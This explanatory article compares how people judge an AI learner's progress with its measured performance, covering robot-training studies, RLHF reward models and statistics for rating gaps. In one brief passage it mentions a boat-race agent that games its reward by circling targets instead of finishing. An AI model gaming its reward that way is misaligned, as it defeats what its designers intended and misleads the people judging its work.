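# Perceived and measured learning when people teach an AI system

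## Teachers, learners and two ways of judging progress

People train many AI systems by watching what the system does and rewarding it, correcting it, rating it or picking the better of two attempts. Anyone who does this for a while forms an opinion of how well the training is going. That opinion sometimes matches the system's measured performance and is sometimes too low or too high.

In a simple example, a cleaning robot moves around a simulated room, a grid of 64 squares with two patches of dirt, some vases and an exit. The robot wanders about, bumps into a vase, starts again and bumps into another. The person teaching it watches and concludes "It didn't learn anything", even though the number of points the robot collects per attempt has been rising for many attempts.

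The case combines two studies. The remark comes from *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), in which 34 people watched videos of such a robot at three stages of its training. The climbing curve comes from a later simulation of the same task in *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026), averaged over five runs of 300 attempts each. On average, the 34 viewers rated the robot as improving from one clip to the next. But when Hilpert and colleagues went back through the 816 written answers from the video study, they found enough similar remarks to call them a pattern, and concluded that observers seem to equate visible success with learning.

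### What the robot does when it learns

The learner is the AI system in training. Here it is a simulated robot, but the term also covers physical robots, classifiers and language models. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries actions, receives numbers that mark the results as good or bad, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. The teacher is the person whose feedback the system learns from, or who watches it in that role. The 34 people only watched, because the researchers asked them to imagine teaching and gave them no way to intervene.

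In the simulation, the robot gets a reward of +0.5 for cleaning each patch of dirt (once per attempt), +1 for reaching the exit and −1 for breaking a vase. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward collected in it. If the robot cleans both patches, reaches the exit and misses every vase, the return is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, the highest possible. If it only hits a vase, the return is −1. If, after a hundred episodes, it cleans both patches and then hits a vase, the return is 0. Someone watching sees a broken vase both times, even though the return has risen by one point.

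The policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here, a situation is the square the robot stands on and the patches it has already cleaned, which makes 64 × 4 = 256 situations. The robot keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will probably follow each possible move in each situation. After each move, it shifts the estimate for that move in that situation a tenth of the way towards a new value based on the reward it received and its estimate for the next move. So the first time the robot steps onto the exit, the estimate for that last step rises from 0 to 0.1, and every other entry stays the same. Researchers call this method Q-learning.

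A learner that always took the move with the highest estimate might never find out that another move was better. Designers therefore make it also try other moves to gather information, which is called exploration. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, contrast exploration with exploitation, which means repeating what has worked. In the cleaning simulation, the learner began by choosing about one move in ten at random. An exploratory step into a vase looks exactly like a mistake, which is one reason a learner can look worse than it is.

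### How people teach

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function (the rule that sets the rewards) in advance and then does not intervene. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person intervenes while the learner is practising.

The simplest way for a person to guide a system's learning is evaluative feedback, a signal of approval or disapproval such as a button press, a slider setting or a spoken "good". *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) reports that most systems that learn from human feedback treat it as a reward. The paper explores a different signal, the teacher's rating of how much progress a robot has made. Ratings in general assign a number to a whole attempt or a single output.

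In a correction, the teacher changes what the learner did. For example, the teacher can take hold of a robot arm mid-movement and push it onto a better path. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) explains that the learning method then assumes the corrected path serves the task better than the original. In a demonstration, the teacher supplies the whole movement while the robot stays passive. A pairwise preference requires much less of the teacher, who looks at two attempts and says which is better. The teacher does not need to be able to do the task or to say how much better the chosen attempt was.

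When people choose for themselves how to teach, they suggest most of these teaching methods and a few more. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, asked the same 34 observers how they would help the robot, and sorted the 204 answers. Some wanted to "give positive feedback when the robot orients towards the mess". Others would have corrected it, shown it a route or given it a map of the room. Some would have fitted a new sensor or removed a few vases, which few training interfaces allow. Others would have done nothing, and some of them thought the robot had already mastered the task, so they decided whether to teach it based on what they believed it had learned.

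Pairwise preferences matter most for language models, where developers use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. They then train the language model further so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward model replaces the hand-written reward function and can score answers that no person has read.

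### The rating, the score and the gap

Perceived learning is the teacher's own judgement of how much the learner has learned or how well it performs. It is called "the rating" here, even where the teacher only makes a remark. In the video study, Hilpert and colleagues asked every participant after each clip to state, in percent, how far they believed the robot had learned the task.

Measured performance, or the score, is the learner's return, success rate or accuracy, computed without the teacher's opinion. The gap is the teacher's rating minus the score, with both on the same scale. For example, if a robot completes 60 percent of its attempts, a teacher who rates it at 20 percent underrates it, with a gap of −40 points, and a teacher who rates it at 90 percent overrates it, with a gap of +30 points.

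The condition about the scale is easy to overlook. "It has learned 20 percent of the task" does not mean the same thing as "it succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts", and a return of 0.7 can be expressed as a percentage only after someone decides which returns count as 0 and as 100.

A gap between a teacher's judgment and the measured score doesn't prove the teacher wrong, because the score may rest on a poor reward function. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi mention an agent in a boat race that learned to earn the most reward by hitting targets along the track instead of heading for the finish. A teacher who judged that the agent raced badly would have had a large negative gap, but would have been right.

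### Why the gap matters more in training

A teacher who misjudges a learner can change the learner, unlike a critic who misjudges a finished product, because the teacher's judgement is also the training signal.

The cleaning robot can show how this would go. In reward shaping, a common way of using feedback, the teacher's signal F is added to the task's own reward R, and the learner trains on the sum:

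R′ = R + F

Suppose the teacher wrongly decides that the robot is moving at random and impatiently sends −1 just as it rolls over some dirt. The task reward R is +0.5, so the sum is −0.5, and the robot's estimate for a good move is likely to fall. If this happens often enough, the robot will start to steer around dirt. The teacher then sees even less cleaning, and the mistaken opinion becomes true. People also react late, so a signal can land on a later move than the one they meant. Some systems leave out R and train on the teacher's signal alone, so no task reward can pull the estimate back up.

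Overrating does its harm by another route. The teacher praises behaviour that still has faults in it, or stops the training too early.

None of this has to happen, because a person can have a low opinion of a learner and still reward every good move correctly. The danger depends on whether a teacher's overall opinion of the learner affects their feedback. Evidence on that question goes back to research with a video game about baking a cake.

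### Sophie's Kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people train a virtual robot called Sophie, a Q-learning agent in a simulated kitchen. Players could train her only by sending rewards between −1 and +1 with the mouse. They continued for as long as they felt necessary, so perceived learning determined when training ended. The experimenter then tested how far Sophie could get in baking a cake alone and paid each player between $5 and $10 according to the result. Only one of the 18 failed to teach her the task. The researchers reported no ratings of her progress, so the gap between perceived and measured learning can't be calculated from this study.

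The study records teachers changing their strategy as their understanding of the learner changed. The researchers had expected feedback to decline as players got used to the task. Instead, the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many players were giving close to one reward per action, or more. In interviews, players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. This explanation rests on what a few players said afterwards, and Thomaz and colleagues call the support for it anecdotal. The activity logs show a related change. Players could aim a reward at a particular object, which made no difference to the algorithm, and many tried this early on but later stopped. These teachers gave the least feedback early in training, when Q-learning benefits most from it.

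The players also favoured praise, and on average 69.8 percent of their rewards were positive. Most players already leaned positive in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so her improvement does not fully explain the praise. The researchers suggested that people were trying to encourage her, or that they gave up on negative rewards because she seemed to ignore them. Either way, counting these teachers' approvals would have been a poor way to judge how well Sophie was doing. The lean towards praise remains a concern in robotics. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, note that it can keep a robot from reaching the best behaviour, and they suspect that a cute appearance makes it worse.

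Part of the problem was that the algorithm could not use all of the players' messages as intended. Of the 18 players, 15 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next. Q-learning cannot use such hints because it treats every reward as feedback on what has just happened. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified Sophie to use guidance, ran a second user study and reported significant improvements on several measures of learning.

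### The same question for language models

People who rate a language model's answers are also teachers in this sense, though their position differs from that of Sophie's players. A rater usually judges one pair of answers at a time and may never see how the model changes. The rater's verdict reaches the language model only indirectly, through a reward model that applies the pattern of many such verdicts to new answers. If raters regularly prefer a wrong answer because it reads well, the reward model can learn that preference along with the sound ones. The question for raters is therefore whether the answers they approve are right, just as the question for Sophie's players was whether their praise tracked her cooking.

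RLHF is now only one component of post-training, the work that developers do on a language model after its initial training on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it alongside a newer method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The newer method suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and the reward need not depend on anyone's opinion. Programs usually can't check an essay or a piece of advice in this way, so developers still rely heavily on what people say they prefer to improve a model's answers to such requests.

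## Measuring the gap between a teacher's rating and the score

The gap is the difference between the teacher's rating and the score, and nearly all the work goes into making the two numbers comparable. Researchers should calculate the score before anyone sees a rating, because a researcher who knows that the teachers said "about halfway" can usually find a scale that gives the same result.

### Choosing what to score

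A success rate is the easiest score to set beside a teacher's percentage, but it treats all failures alike. The return gives credit for dirt cleaned before a vase breaks, so it picks up progress that the success rate misses. The price is a conversion:

score = 100 × (G − L) / (H − L)

G is the average return, and L and H are the returns that count as 0 and 100 percent. Suppose the robot's average return is 0.7 per attempt. If −1 (a broken vase and nothing else) counts as 0 percent and the maximum of 2 counts as 100, the score is 57. But a robot that never moves gets a return of 0, and if that counts as 0 percent, as it reasonably could, the score is 35. A teacher who says "45 percent" underrates the robot by 12 points on the first scale and overrates it by 10 on the second.

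Neither scale is wrong, but the researcher should pick one in advance, keep it for the whole study, and distrust any finding of overrating that disappears on the other scale. All of this assumes that the reward function measures what the teacher cares about, which it may not, as in the boat race.

It is also useful to score both the attempts that the teacher saw and the frozen policy. The frozen policy is a saved copy of the learner (a checkpoint), run on a fixed set of test cases with learning and exploration switched off. The two scores may be far apart because exploratory moves can hide the learner's skill.

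In Sena and Howard's *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019), 36 workers at a horticultural site taught a robot arm to lift plants out of a tray and drop them in a bin. The tray had 100 positions and each attempt took about 25 seconds, so watching the robot try every position would have taken a teacher about 42 minutes, but teaching sessions lasted at most 15 minutes. Sena and Howard therefore computed the robot's planned movement for all 100 positions and counted how many met the criteria for success. They did the same for a grid of 140 starting points in a maze task with 30 other people.

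Watching the robot repeat its last lesson is a poor substitute for such a test. In one version of the plant task, the robot replayed each movement right after the teacher demonstrated it. A replay can reveal a mistake in the demonstration, but it shows nothing about the other 99 positions.

With both scores in hand, the gap splits in two:

rating − policy score = (rating − seen score) + (seen score − policy score)

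Suppose a teacher watches five attempts, sees one success and rates the learner at 30 percent, while the frozen policy succeeds in 60 percent of a long test. The teacher underrates the learner by 30 points, even though the rating is 10 points higher than the 20 percent success rate in the attempts they watched. The rating is too low because that sample was 40 points below the learner's real level. Seeing more representative attempts would help this teacher, but a lesson in judging robots probably wouldn't.

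### How many episodes are enough

A score from a handful of attempts is mostly noise. If a learner succeeds with probability p and the researcher runs n independent episodes, the standard error of the measured success rate (its typical distance from the true rate) is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the true success rate is 60 percent, a score measured over 20 episodes has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/20) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points, so the score could easily fall anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. With 100 episodes, the standard error is about 5 points, and halving that takes 400 episodes.

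Telling two versions of a learner apart is harder still, because both scores are noisy. The usual approximation for the number of episodes per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, the chance of detecting a real difference. For true success rates of 60 and 70 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.45/0.01, or about 350 episodes per version. At 25 seconds an episode, a physical robot would take nearly two and a half hours to test each version. Detecting a difference between 60 and 80 percent takes only about 80 episodes per version.

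In about three out of ten comparisons that use 20 episodes per version, a learner with a 70 percent success rate will score no higher than one with a 60 percent success rate. A teacher who insists that the robot has improved may then be right even though the score shows no improvement.

The standard error of the mean return is the standard deviation of the returns divided by the square root of the number of returns. Running every version on the same test cases and comparing the results case by case removes some of the noise. The score should come from the one learner the teacher judged, not from an average over several training runs, which researchers often use to draw learning curves.

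The same arithmetic limits what anyone could know from watching. For a learner with a true success rate of 60 percent, the rate observed over five attempts has a standard error of 22 points. An observer who reported the observed rate perfectly would still miss the true rate by about that much, so it would be unfair to call a gap of that size a failure of judgement. Adding more viewers of the same five attempts does not help, because chance variation in those attempts shifts all their ratings in the same direction.

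Noise can also mislead a rule for when to stop training. Hilpert and colleagues trained both robots in their video study (one cleaned, the other pushed a box of medication across a table) until they had succeeded five times in a row. A learner whose success rate is stuck at 60 percent will succeed five times in a row after about 30 attempts on average. The rule is safer when both the policy and the environment are deterministic, because every attempt from the same start then ends the same way.

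### Asking for the rating

An advantage of asking viewers directly what percentage the robot has learned is that the difference between their answer and the robot's score seems easy to calculate. Hilpert and colleagues asked this question first after each clip, before viewers explained the robot's goals and decisions. But "learned" is vague, and some viewers may think of it as the share of the room that the robot seems to know. Each clip also covered about a third of the training and combined attempts by several versions of the policy, so a viewer could rate either the last version or the average. Showing only one version per clip removes this second ambiguity.

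In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) used an agreement scale to compare teachers' ratings of a virtual agent with its performance. The 87 teachers worked online and taught the agent to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Afterwards the teachers marked how strongly they agreed that the agent had "correctly learned" each rule. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the average probability that the agent gave to the correct bin for the objects the rule covered. A positive result meant that the teacher overrated the agent.

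Asking about each rule separately was a good decision. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on the inner ring and 0.3 on the outer, and a teacher rates both at 0.6. The average gap is zero, but the teacher is off by 0.3 on each rule and doesn't know which one needs more examples.

An agreement scale mixes how much the teacher thinks the agent has learned with how sure the teacher is. On a seven-point scale, a rating of 5 converts to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A teacher who thinks the agent has probably mastered the rule might mark 5, and so might a teacher who is certain it gets two-thirds of the objects right. Taking the difference between the rating and the score makes sense only for the second teacher.

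Asking the teacher for a forecast avoids the problem. The answer to "How many of its next 20 attempts will succeed?" is on the same scale as the score, and the researcher can check it by running the frozen policy. This is probably the best single question for measuring the gap.

A forecast of the learner's next move measures whether the teacher knows the policy, which is separate from how good the policy is. A teacher might correctly predict that the robot will turn left into the vase. With four possible moves, blind guessing is right 25 percent of the time. If the robot picks one move in ten at random, even a teacher who knows its policy exactly can be right only about 92 percent of the time, so the test should use the frozen policy. In Huang and colleagues' study, the agent instead predicted where the teacher was about to put an object. Its guesses gave the teacher information about the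 agent but did not measure the teacher's judgement.

Pairwise choice between two attempts or two checkpoints needs no common scale, but without one it can't produce a signed gap. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that someone who picks the better of two poor attempts can't also say that both are bad. Their 20 participants judged one- to two-second videos of simulated robots and averaged about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 pairwise choices. However, those ratings had only two levels, and a percentage rating might well take longer.

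The best number of levels for a rating scale is uncertain. White and colleagues had one expert, an author of the paper, train a simulated running robot with scales of two to eight levels. The robot did better with three to seven levels than with two or eight. The test measured training results, with one rater and three runs per scale, so it is weak evidence about how accurately people judge. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, let eight participants choose their own number of levels, and they used 4 to 12. They also often gave different ratings to attempts with similar returns. They may have been inconsistent, or they may have seen something in the behaviour that the return left out.

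People use scales differently, so a 6 from one teacher and an 8 from another may express the same opinion. One person's standards can also shift, as Kharyal and colleagues note. After an hour of watching a robot fall over, a teacher may use "good" to mean "stays upright", and a week later to mean "runs fast". A simple check is to show the teacher an early clip again near the end. If the rating has changed, so has the teacher's standard.

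Asking teachers how well they understand the learner cannot replace these measurements. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues had 17 students teach a physical robot, which turned its head towards the bin where it expected the object to go. Eight of them misread the gaze, for example as a nod. They still found it easier to tell what the robot knew when it used its gaze, but their estimates of what it had learned became no more accurate. A questionnaire that asked only about ease would have made the gaze seem helpful despite the misunderstanding. The group is small, and the researchers treat the results of this experiment as trends.

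### When to ask and what to hide

The best time to ask for a rating is right after each checkpoint, while the teacher remembers the behaviour. A single question at the end can't show when the teacher formed an opinion or whether it changed. Asking after every attempt interrupts the teaching and may make people watch more closely than they otherwise would.

The score should stay hidden until the last rating is in. A teacher who can see the robot's points may simply repeat them, and the ratings then don't measure the teacher's own judgment. Teachers should still know the rules of the task. Hilpert and colleagues told their viewers what the robot was supposed to do and how the rewards worked, which is sensible, since a viewer who doesn't know that the robot loses a point for breaking a vase can't judge how much a broken vase matters.

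Anything that reveals the learner's knowledge should come late for the same reason. Huang and colleagues had every teacher work first without the agent's predictions and then with them. In the opposite order, teachers could have worked out how the agent learned and used that insight in the round without predictions. The drawback of a fixed order is that any benefit of practice also appears in the second round. To reduce this practice effect, the online teachers did a practice task first and had to pass a quiz on the sorting rules.

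### Watching compared with teaching

Hilpert and colleagues had people watch the robot without intervening because, in active teaching, a teacher's expectations shape the feedback, the feedback changes the robot, and the changed robot then confirms or contradicts those expectations. People who only watch can't influence the robot. They all see the same behaviour, so one score applies to every viewer and differences between their ratings come from the viewers.

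Still, most of the practical interest is in people who actually teach, and a result from viewers may not apply to them. Teachers put effort into the learner and may want it to have succeeded. They may also see less of its behaviour, because a robot that learns from demonstrations may not show any until the lesson is over. Each teacher also produces a different learner that needs its own score, so the 350 episodes per version become 350 per version for each teacher.

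A paired design can separate the effect of teaching from the effect of watching the learner. The researcher records each teaching session and shows it to a second person, who only watches. Both people rate the learner, and the researcher compares each rating with the learner's score. If the teacher's gap is 15 points higher than the viewer's, the act of teaching probably accounts for the difference, provided the study has enough pairs to average out personal rating habits.

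Some researchers never ask for a rating and infer the teacher's opinion from what the teacher does. In Sena and Howard's framework, a teacher who stops while the robot still fails in some positions has overestimated it, and a teacher who keeps giving demonstrations that add nothing has underestimated how much each demonstration helped. This method requires no extra data collection, but people stop for other reasons too. Teachers who saw the robot try five test positions after every demonstration left more positions uncovered in total than teachers in any other condition. Sena and Howard suggest that these teachers may have thought the robot was ready, or may have run out of time, since watching five attempts took about two minutes. Asking the teachers a single direct question would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

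### Comparing the ratings with the scores

Take a learner that improves from 10 to 90 percent over five checkpoints, and two teachers who rate it at each.

| Checkpoint | Score | Teacher A | A's gap | Teacher B | B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | +30 | 50 | +40 |
| 2 | 20 | 45 | +25 | 70 | +50 |
| 3 | 50 | 60 | +10 | 40 | −10 |
| 4 | 80 | 75 | −5 | 60 | −20 |
| 5 | 90 | 80 | −10 | 30 | −60 |
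| Mean | 50 | 60 | +10 | 50 | 0 |

The mean signed gap, which is the average of the gap column, is +10 for A and 0 for B. B's mean is zero only because a total of 90 points of overrating at the first two checkpoints cancels 90 points of underrating at the last three, yet B counts as the better judge by this measure.

The mean absolute error ignores the signs. For A it is (30 + 25 + 10 + 5 + 10)/5 = 16 points, and for B it is (40 + 50 + 10 + 20 + 60)/5 = 36. This ranks the teachers more sensibly, but it does not show whether either of them noticed the learner improving.

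The slope does. It is the number of points by which the rating rises, on average, when the score rises by one point:

slope = Σ(s − s̄)(r − r̄) / Σ(s − s̄)²

Here s is the score, r is the rating, and s̄ and r̄ are their means. The scores differ from their mean by −40, −30, 0, 30 and 40 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 5,000. A's ratings differ from their mean by −20, −15, 0, 15 and 20 points. Multiplying each score difference by the matching rating difference and adding the products gives 2,500, which divided by 5,000 gives A a slope of 0.5. B's ratings differ from their mean by 0, 20, −10, 10 and −20 points, so the products add up to −1,100 and the slope is −0.22. Per checkpoint, the score rises by 22 points, A's ratings rise by 11, and B's fall by 5.

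A rank correlation asks only about order. Spearman's version runs from −1 to 1:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For each checkpoint, d is the difference between its rank by score and its rank by rating. A's ratings put all five checkpoints in the same order as the scores, so every d is zero and ρ is 1. B's ratings rank the checkpoints 3, 5, 2, 4, 1. The squared differences add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/120 = −0.5.

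So A, who rates the learner 10 points too high on average, can still tell that it is improving, while B can't, despite having no average gap. A's rating is always 35 plus half the score, so anyone who knew this rule could recover the score by doubling the rating and subtracting 70. No similar correction would recover the score from B's ratings.

If each teacher stopped training once their rating reached 70, A would stop at the fourth checkpoint, when the learner scored 80 percent, and B would stop at the second, when the learner scored 20 percent.

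Five checkpoints are very few. Someone who handed out B's five ratings in random order would get a correlation of −0.5 or lower about 22 percent of the time, so there is no good reason to think that B tends to rate the learner higher when it scores lower. A's perfect order would come up by chance only once in 120 tries, but it may reflect an expectation that practice helps. A teacher who never looked at the screen could get a perfect rank correlation by raising the rating a little each time. A study can guard against this by shuffling the clips or including a learner that does not improve. If A's ratings rise for that learner too, A is probably rating by elapsed time rather than performance.

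A slope below 1 may be partly due to how the ratings and scores were measured. Teachers may avoid the ends of a scale whatever they think, and noise in the measured scores pulls the slope towards zero.

The researcher should calculate these figures for each teacher before averaging across teachers. The averages of A's and B's ratings are 45, 57.5, 50, 67.5 and 55, which have a mean gap of +5 and a rank correlation of 0.5 with the score. These figures suggest a moderately perceptive teacher, which neither A nor B is.

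When the teacher has made pairwise choices, a related statistic called Kendall's tau-b does the job. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a measure built on it, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, to test whether a reward function ranks behaviour as a person does. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) writes it as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P counts the pairs that the person ranks in the same order as the return, and Q counts those ranked in the opposite order. X₀ counts pairs that tie only by return, and Y₀ counts pairs that tie only in the person's opinion. The measure was designed to test a reward function against a person's judgement, but the arithmetic is the same when the person's judgement is being tested. Suppose a teacher compares ten pairs of attempts whose returns differ, ranks seven in the same order as the return and one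 in the opposite order, and calls two equal. The result is 6/√(8 × 10) = 0.67. The teacher doesn't have to compare every possible pair, which helps when only half an hour is available.

The mean gap can also be misleading when people rate language models, as it is for B. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and a rater approves 60. The gap is zero, but if the rater approved 45 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, the false approval rate (the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts as right) is 15 out of 40, or 37.5 percent. When people rate single outputs, the researcher has to check each verdict against the right answer, because the totals can match by chance.

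### How well schoolteachers judge their pupils

Decades of school data provide a comparison for interpreting the correlation between a teacher's rating and the score. Educational researchers ask teachers to judge their pupils' achievement, test the pupils, and correlate the judgments with the test scores. In a review of 16 studies, Hoge and Coladarci found a median correlation of 0.66, with a range of 0.28 to 0.92. A larger meta-analysis by Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller (2012) combined 75 studies. According to *Absolute and Relative Judgment Accuracy*, their statistical model gave an overall association of 0.63, which corresponded to a typical correlation of 0.53. Individual results ranged from −0.03, essentially no relation, to 0.84.

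If judgements and test scores both follow a bell curve, a teacher whose judgements correlate with scores at 0.63 can tell which of two randomly chosen pupils did better on the test about 72 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.53, the figure is about 68 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. Schoolteachers are clearly better than chance, but they are often wrong, even though many of them have known the pupils for months and marked their work.

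Teachers are less accurate when they judge qualities that are harder to see. *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (Machts, Kaiser and colleagues, 2016) combined 33 studies of how teachers judge intelligence, giftedness, creativity and other abilities. The average correlation was 0.43, according to *What Do Teachers Think About Their Students’ Inclusion?*, again with wide variation between studies. A teacher's rating of how much a robot "understands" will probably be less accurate than their estimate of how often it will reach the exit.

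These figures are correlations, so they do not measure the gap. A teacher who overestimated every pupil by 30 points would still have a perfect correlation. *Teachers’ and Parents’ Assessments of Primary School Children’s Intellectual Investment* explains that educational researchers therefore separate relative accuracy, the correlation, from absolute accuracy, how closely the judgement matches the pupil's level. Kaufmann's *Teachers’ judgment accuracy* also concerns relative accuracy. It updated the databases of earlier meta-analyses and combined the results by a psychometric method, which adjusts for measurement error. *Comparing teacher and student perspectives* notes that studies comparing the different measures find discrepancies, so it is hard to speak of a teacher's accuracy in general.

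A more serious problem with using 0.63 as a yardstick for people who teach robots is that the school studies compare pupils with one another. According to *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension*, the teachers in them gave one judgement per pupil, or the researchers averaged several into one, so the results can't show whether a teacher knows which material a particular pupil has learned well and which badly. They also don't show whether a teacher can see one pupil improving from month to month. For a fair comparison with schoolteachers, people would have to rank several robots at the same stage of training. Teacher A's perfect correlation is across five checkpoints of one learner, so it doesn't show that A is a better judge than the average schoolteacher.

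## How closely ratings and scores agree in published studies

In the video study by Hilpert and colleagues, 34 viewers rated both the cleaning robot and the robot arm that pushed the medication box. For both robots, the average rating followed the measured progress well, rising from clip to clip as the return did.

The viewers' ranking of the two robots also matched the returns, including a reversal during training. Early on, viewers thought the cleaning robot was learning faster than the arm, and by the end they thought the opposite. This reversal is better evidence than the rise in ratings alone, because someone who simply expects practice to help would raise both robots' ratings but have no reason to switch their order. The written answers are also consistent with the ratings, since remarks that a robot lacked knowledge had almost disappeared by the last clips.

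Still, this comparison rests on six average ratings and two learning curves. Two random guesses about which robot was ahead would both be right one time in four. The reversal also depends on how the researcher puts the returns on one scale, since the arm earned 1,000 points for delivering the box and the cleaning robot earned at most one point at a time.

An average rating can also be much more accurate than the individual ratings in it. Suppose individual viewers typically miss the score by 25 points in random directions. The average of 34 such viewers will typically miss it by only about 4 points, so it could follow the return closely even if most of the viewers judged it badly. Hilpert and colleagues did not report a correlation or a gap for individual viewers, because they asked the question as a manipulation check, to confirm that people noticed the robots improving before analysing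 what those people wrote.

The conditions were also favourable. The researchers had added the dirt patches as visible milestones. Viewers did not teach the robots, and they could replay each clip before answering. Both robots learned their tasks, so viewers never had to recognise one that wasn't learning.

### Ratings from people who trained the agents

In one study where people taught the agents themselves, their ratings ranked two agents in the same order as the return did. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018), 24 people each trained both agents in Radiation World, a game where the agent must find an injured person and take them to an exit while avoiding a radiation leak. None of them was a machine learning expert, and they included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran.

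One agent followed the teacher's directions. If the teacher said "right", it moved right for several steps and repeated that move whenever it returned to those squares. The other agent used an existing method called Policy Shaping to learn from spoken praise and criticism, which a program sorted into positive and negative. Both agents used the same version of Q-learning.

After training each agent, the teachers rated its performance and intelligence from 0 to 10, along with how frustrating it was, how clearly it used their input and how fast it responded. The agent that took orders was rated significantly better on all five. It also earned a higher average reward, finished its attempts in fewer steps and took less time to train, although the teachers gave both agents about the same amount of input.

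Two agents allow only one comparison, and ratings and scores could rank them in the same order by chance half the time. A bigger problem is that the agents accepted different kinds of instruction. The first agent followed every order its teacher gave, so the teacher was largely judging a policy that he or she had dictated. People probably would not misjudge such an agent badly.

The reasons teachers gave also suggest that their ratings reflected more than the agent's learning. Feigh and Krening, in *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, report that teachers judged an agent's intelligence mainly by whether it did what they told it, how quickly it learned and how much input it needed. One teacher preferred the first agent because it "followed my comments and completed the task multiple times", a reason that covers both obedience and success.

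"Performance" was ambiguous too. Feigh and Krening define the rating as how well people felt the algorithm had learned, while Krening describes the result as how well the agent completed the task the way the person intended. These can differ. In Krening's simulations of the game, the shortest route ran beside the radiation, took 10 steps and earned a return of 102. A route that avoided the radiation took 12 steps and earned 100. A teacher who wanted the safer route could reasonably give the agent that took it a higher rating, despite its lower return.

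In a follow-up experiment, Feigh and Krening had 24 novices each train four versions of a Q-learning agent using only orders ("left", "right", "up" or "down") and no criticism. One version followed each instruction for five steps and another for a single step. A third waited two seconds before acting, and the last followed instructions only some of the time. The five-step version earned more reward in less time than the delayed and unreliable versions, and teachers liked working with it best. They thought the delayed version was the least intelligent.

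Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, compared the same four designs in a Minecraft maze that the teachers could only partly see. One experiment had 24 people, and another, which added a water hazard, had 30. The unreliable agent, which followed instructions 60 percent of the time, earned significantly less reward than the others and consistently got the worst ratings.

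Ratings and scores agreed less closely among the highest-scoring agents. The single-step version earned the most reward, but Srivastava and colleagues concluded that a short delay could give teachers a better overall experience. That experience included frustration and clarity as well as perceived performance, so a teacher could prefer the delayed agent without misjudging how much reward it earned.

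An agent that ignores two out of five instructions will probably annoy its teacher and do worse at the task, so the low ratings might reflect the disobedience, the low return or both. Testing an agent that promptly followed every instruction but learned nothing would help separate the two, because a teacher who rated its learning highly would be rating its obedience.

### Robots that forget

Teachers also notice when a learner gets worse. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023), 60 university students taught a robot the names of 25 household objects over five sessions, about six days apart on average. In each session, the teacher put five new objects on a table, typed their names on a tablet and saved pictures of them. The teacher then asked the robot to find objects, and it pointed to its choices.

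Each teacher worked with one of three learning methods, with 20 people per method. Fine-tuning trains the robot's neural network only on the current session's objects, so the robot tends to forget earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Joint training keeps all the old pictures and trains on them again each time. Centroid-based concept learning summarises each object as a few typical points and does not change those points when new objects arrive.

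The fine-tuned robot found about 50 percent of the objects in the first session, 30 percent in the second and 25 percent after that. Its teachers' trust in it fell from 2.52 to 1.51 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their usability score fell from 73 to 59 out of 100. After the first session, people rated the competence of all three robots about equally. By the last session, they rated the fine-tuned robot 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 7, the centroid robot 4.49 and the joint-training robot 4.63.

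For the other two robots, the ratings followed accuracy less closely. The jointly trained robot's accuracy fell from about 60 to 45 percent after the second session, with no significant change in trust. The centroid robot's accuracy stayed at about 50 percent, but trust in it fell from 3.07 to 2.63 by the fourth session. In the first session, the centroid and fine-tuned robots both found about half of the objects, yet trust in the fine-tuned one was already half a point lower. This gap is half as large as the whole drop in trust that followed four sessions of forgetting. With only 20 people per robot, chance differences between the groups may explain some of it.

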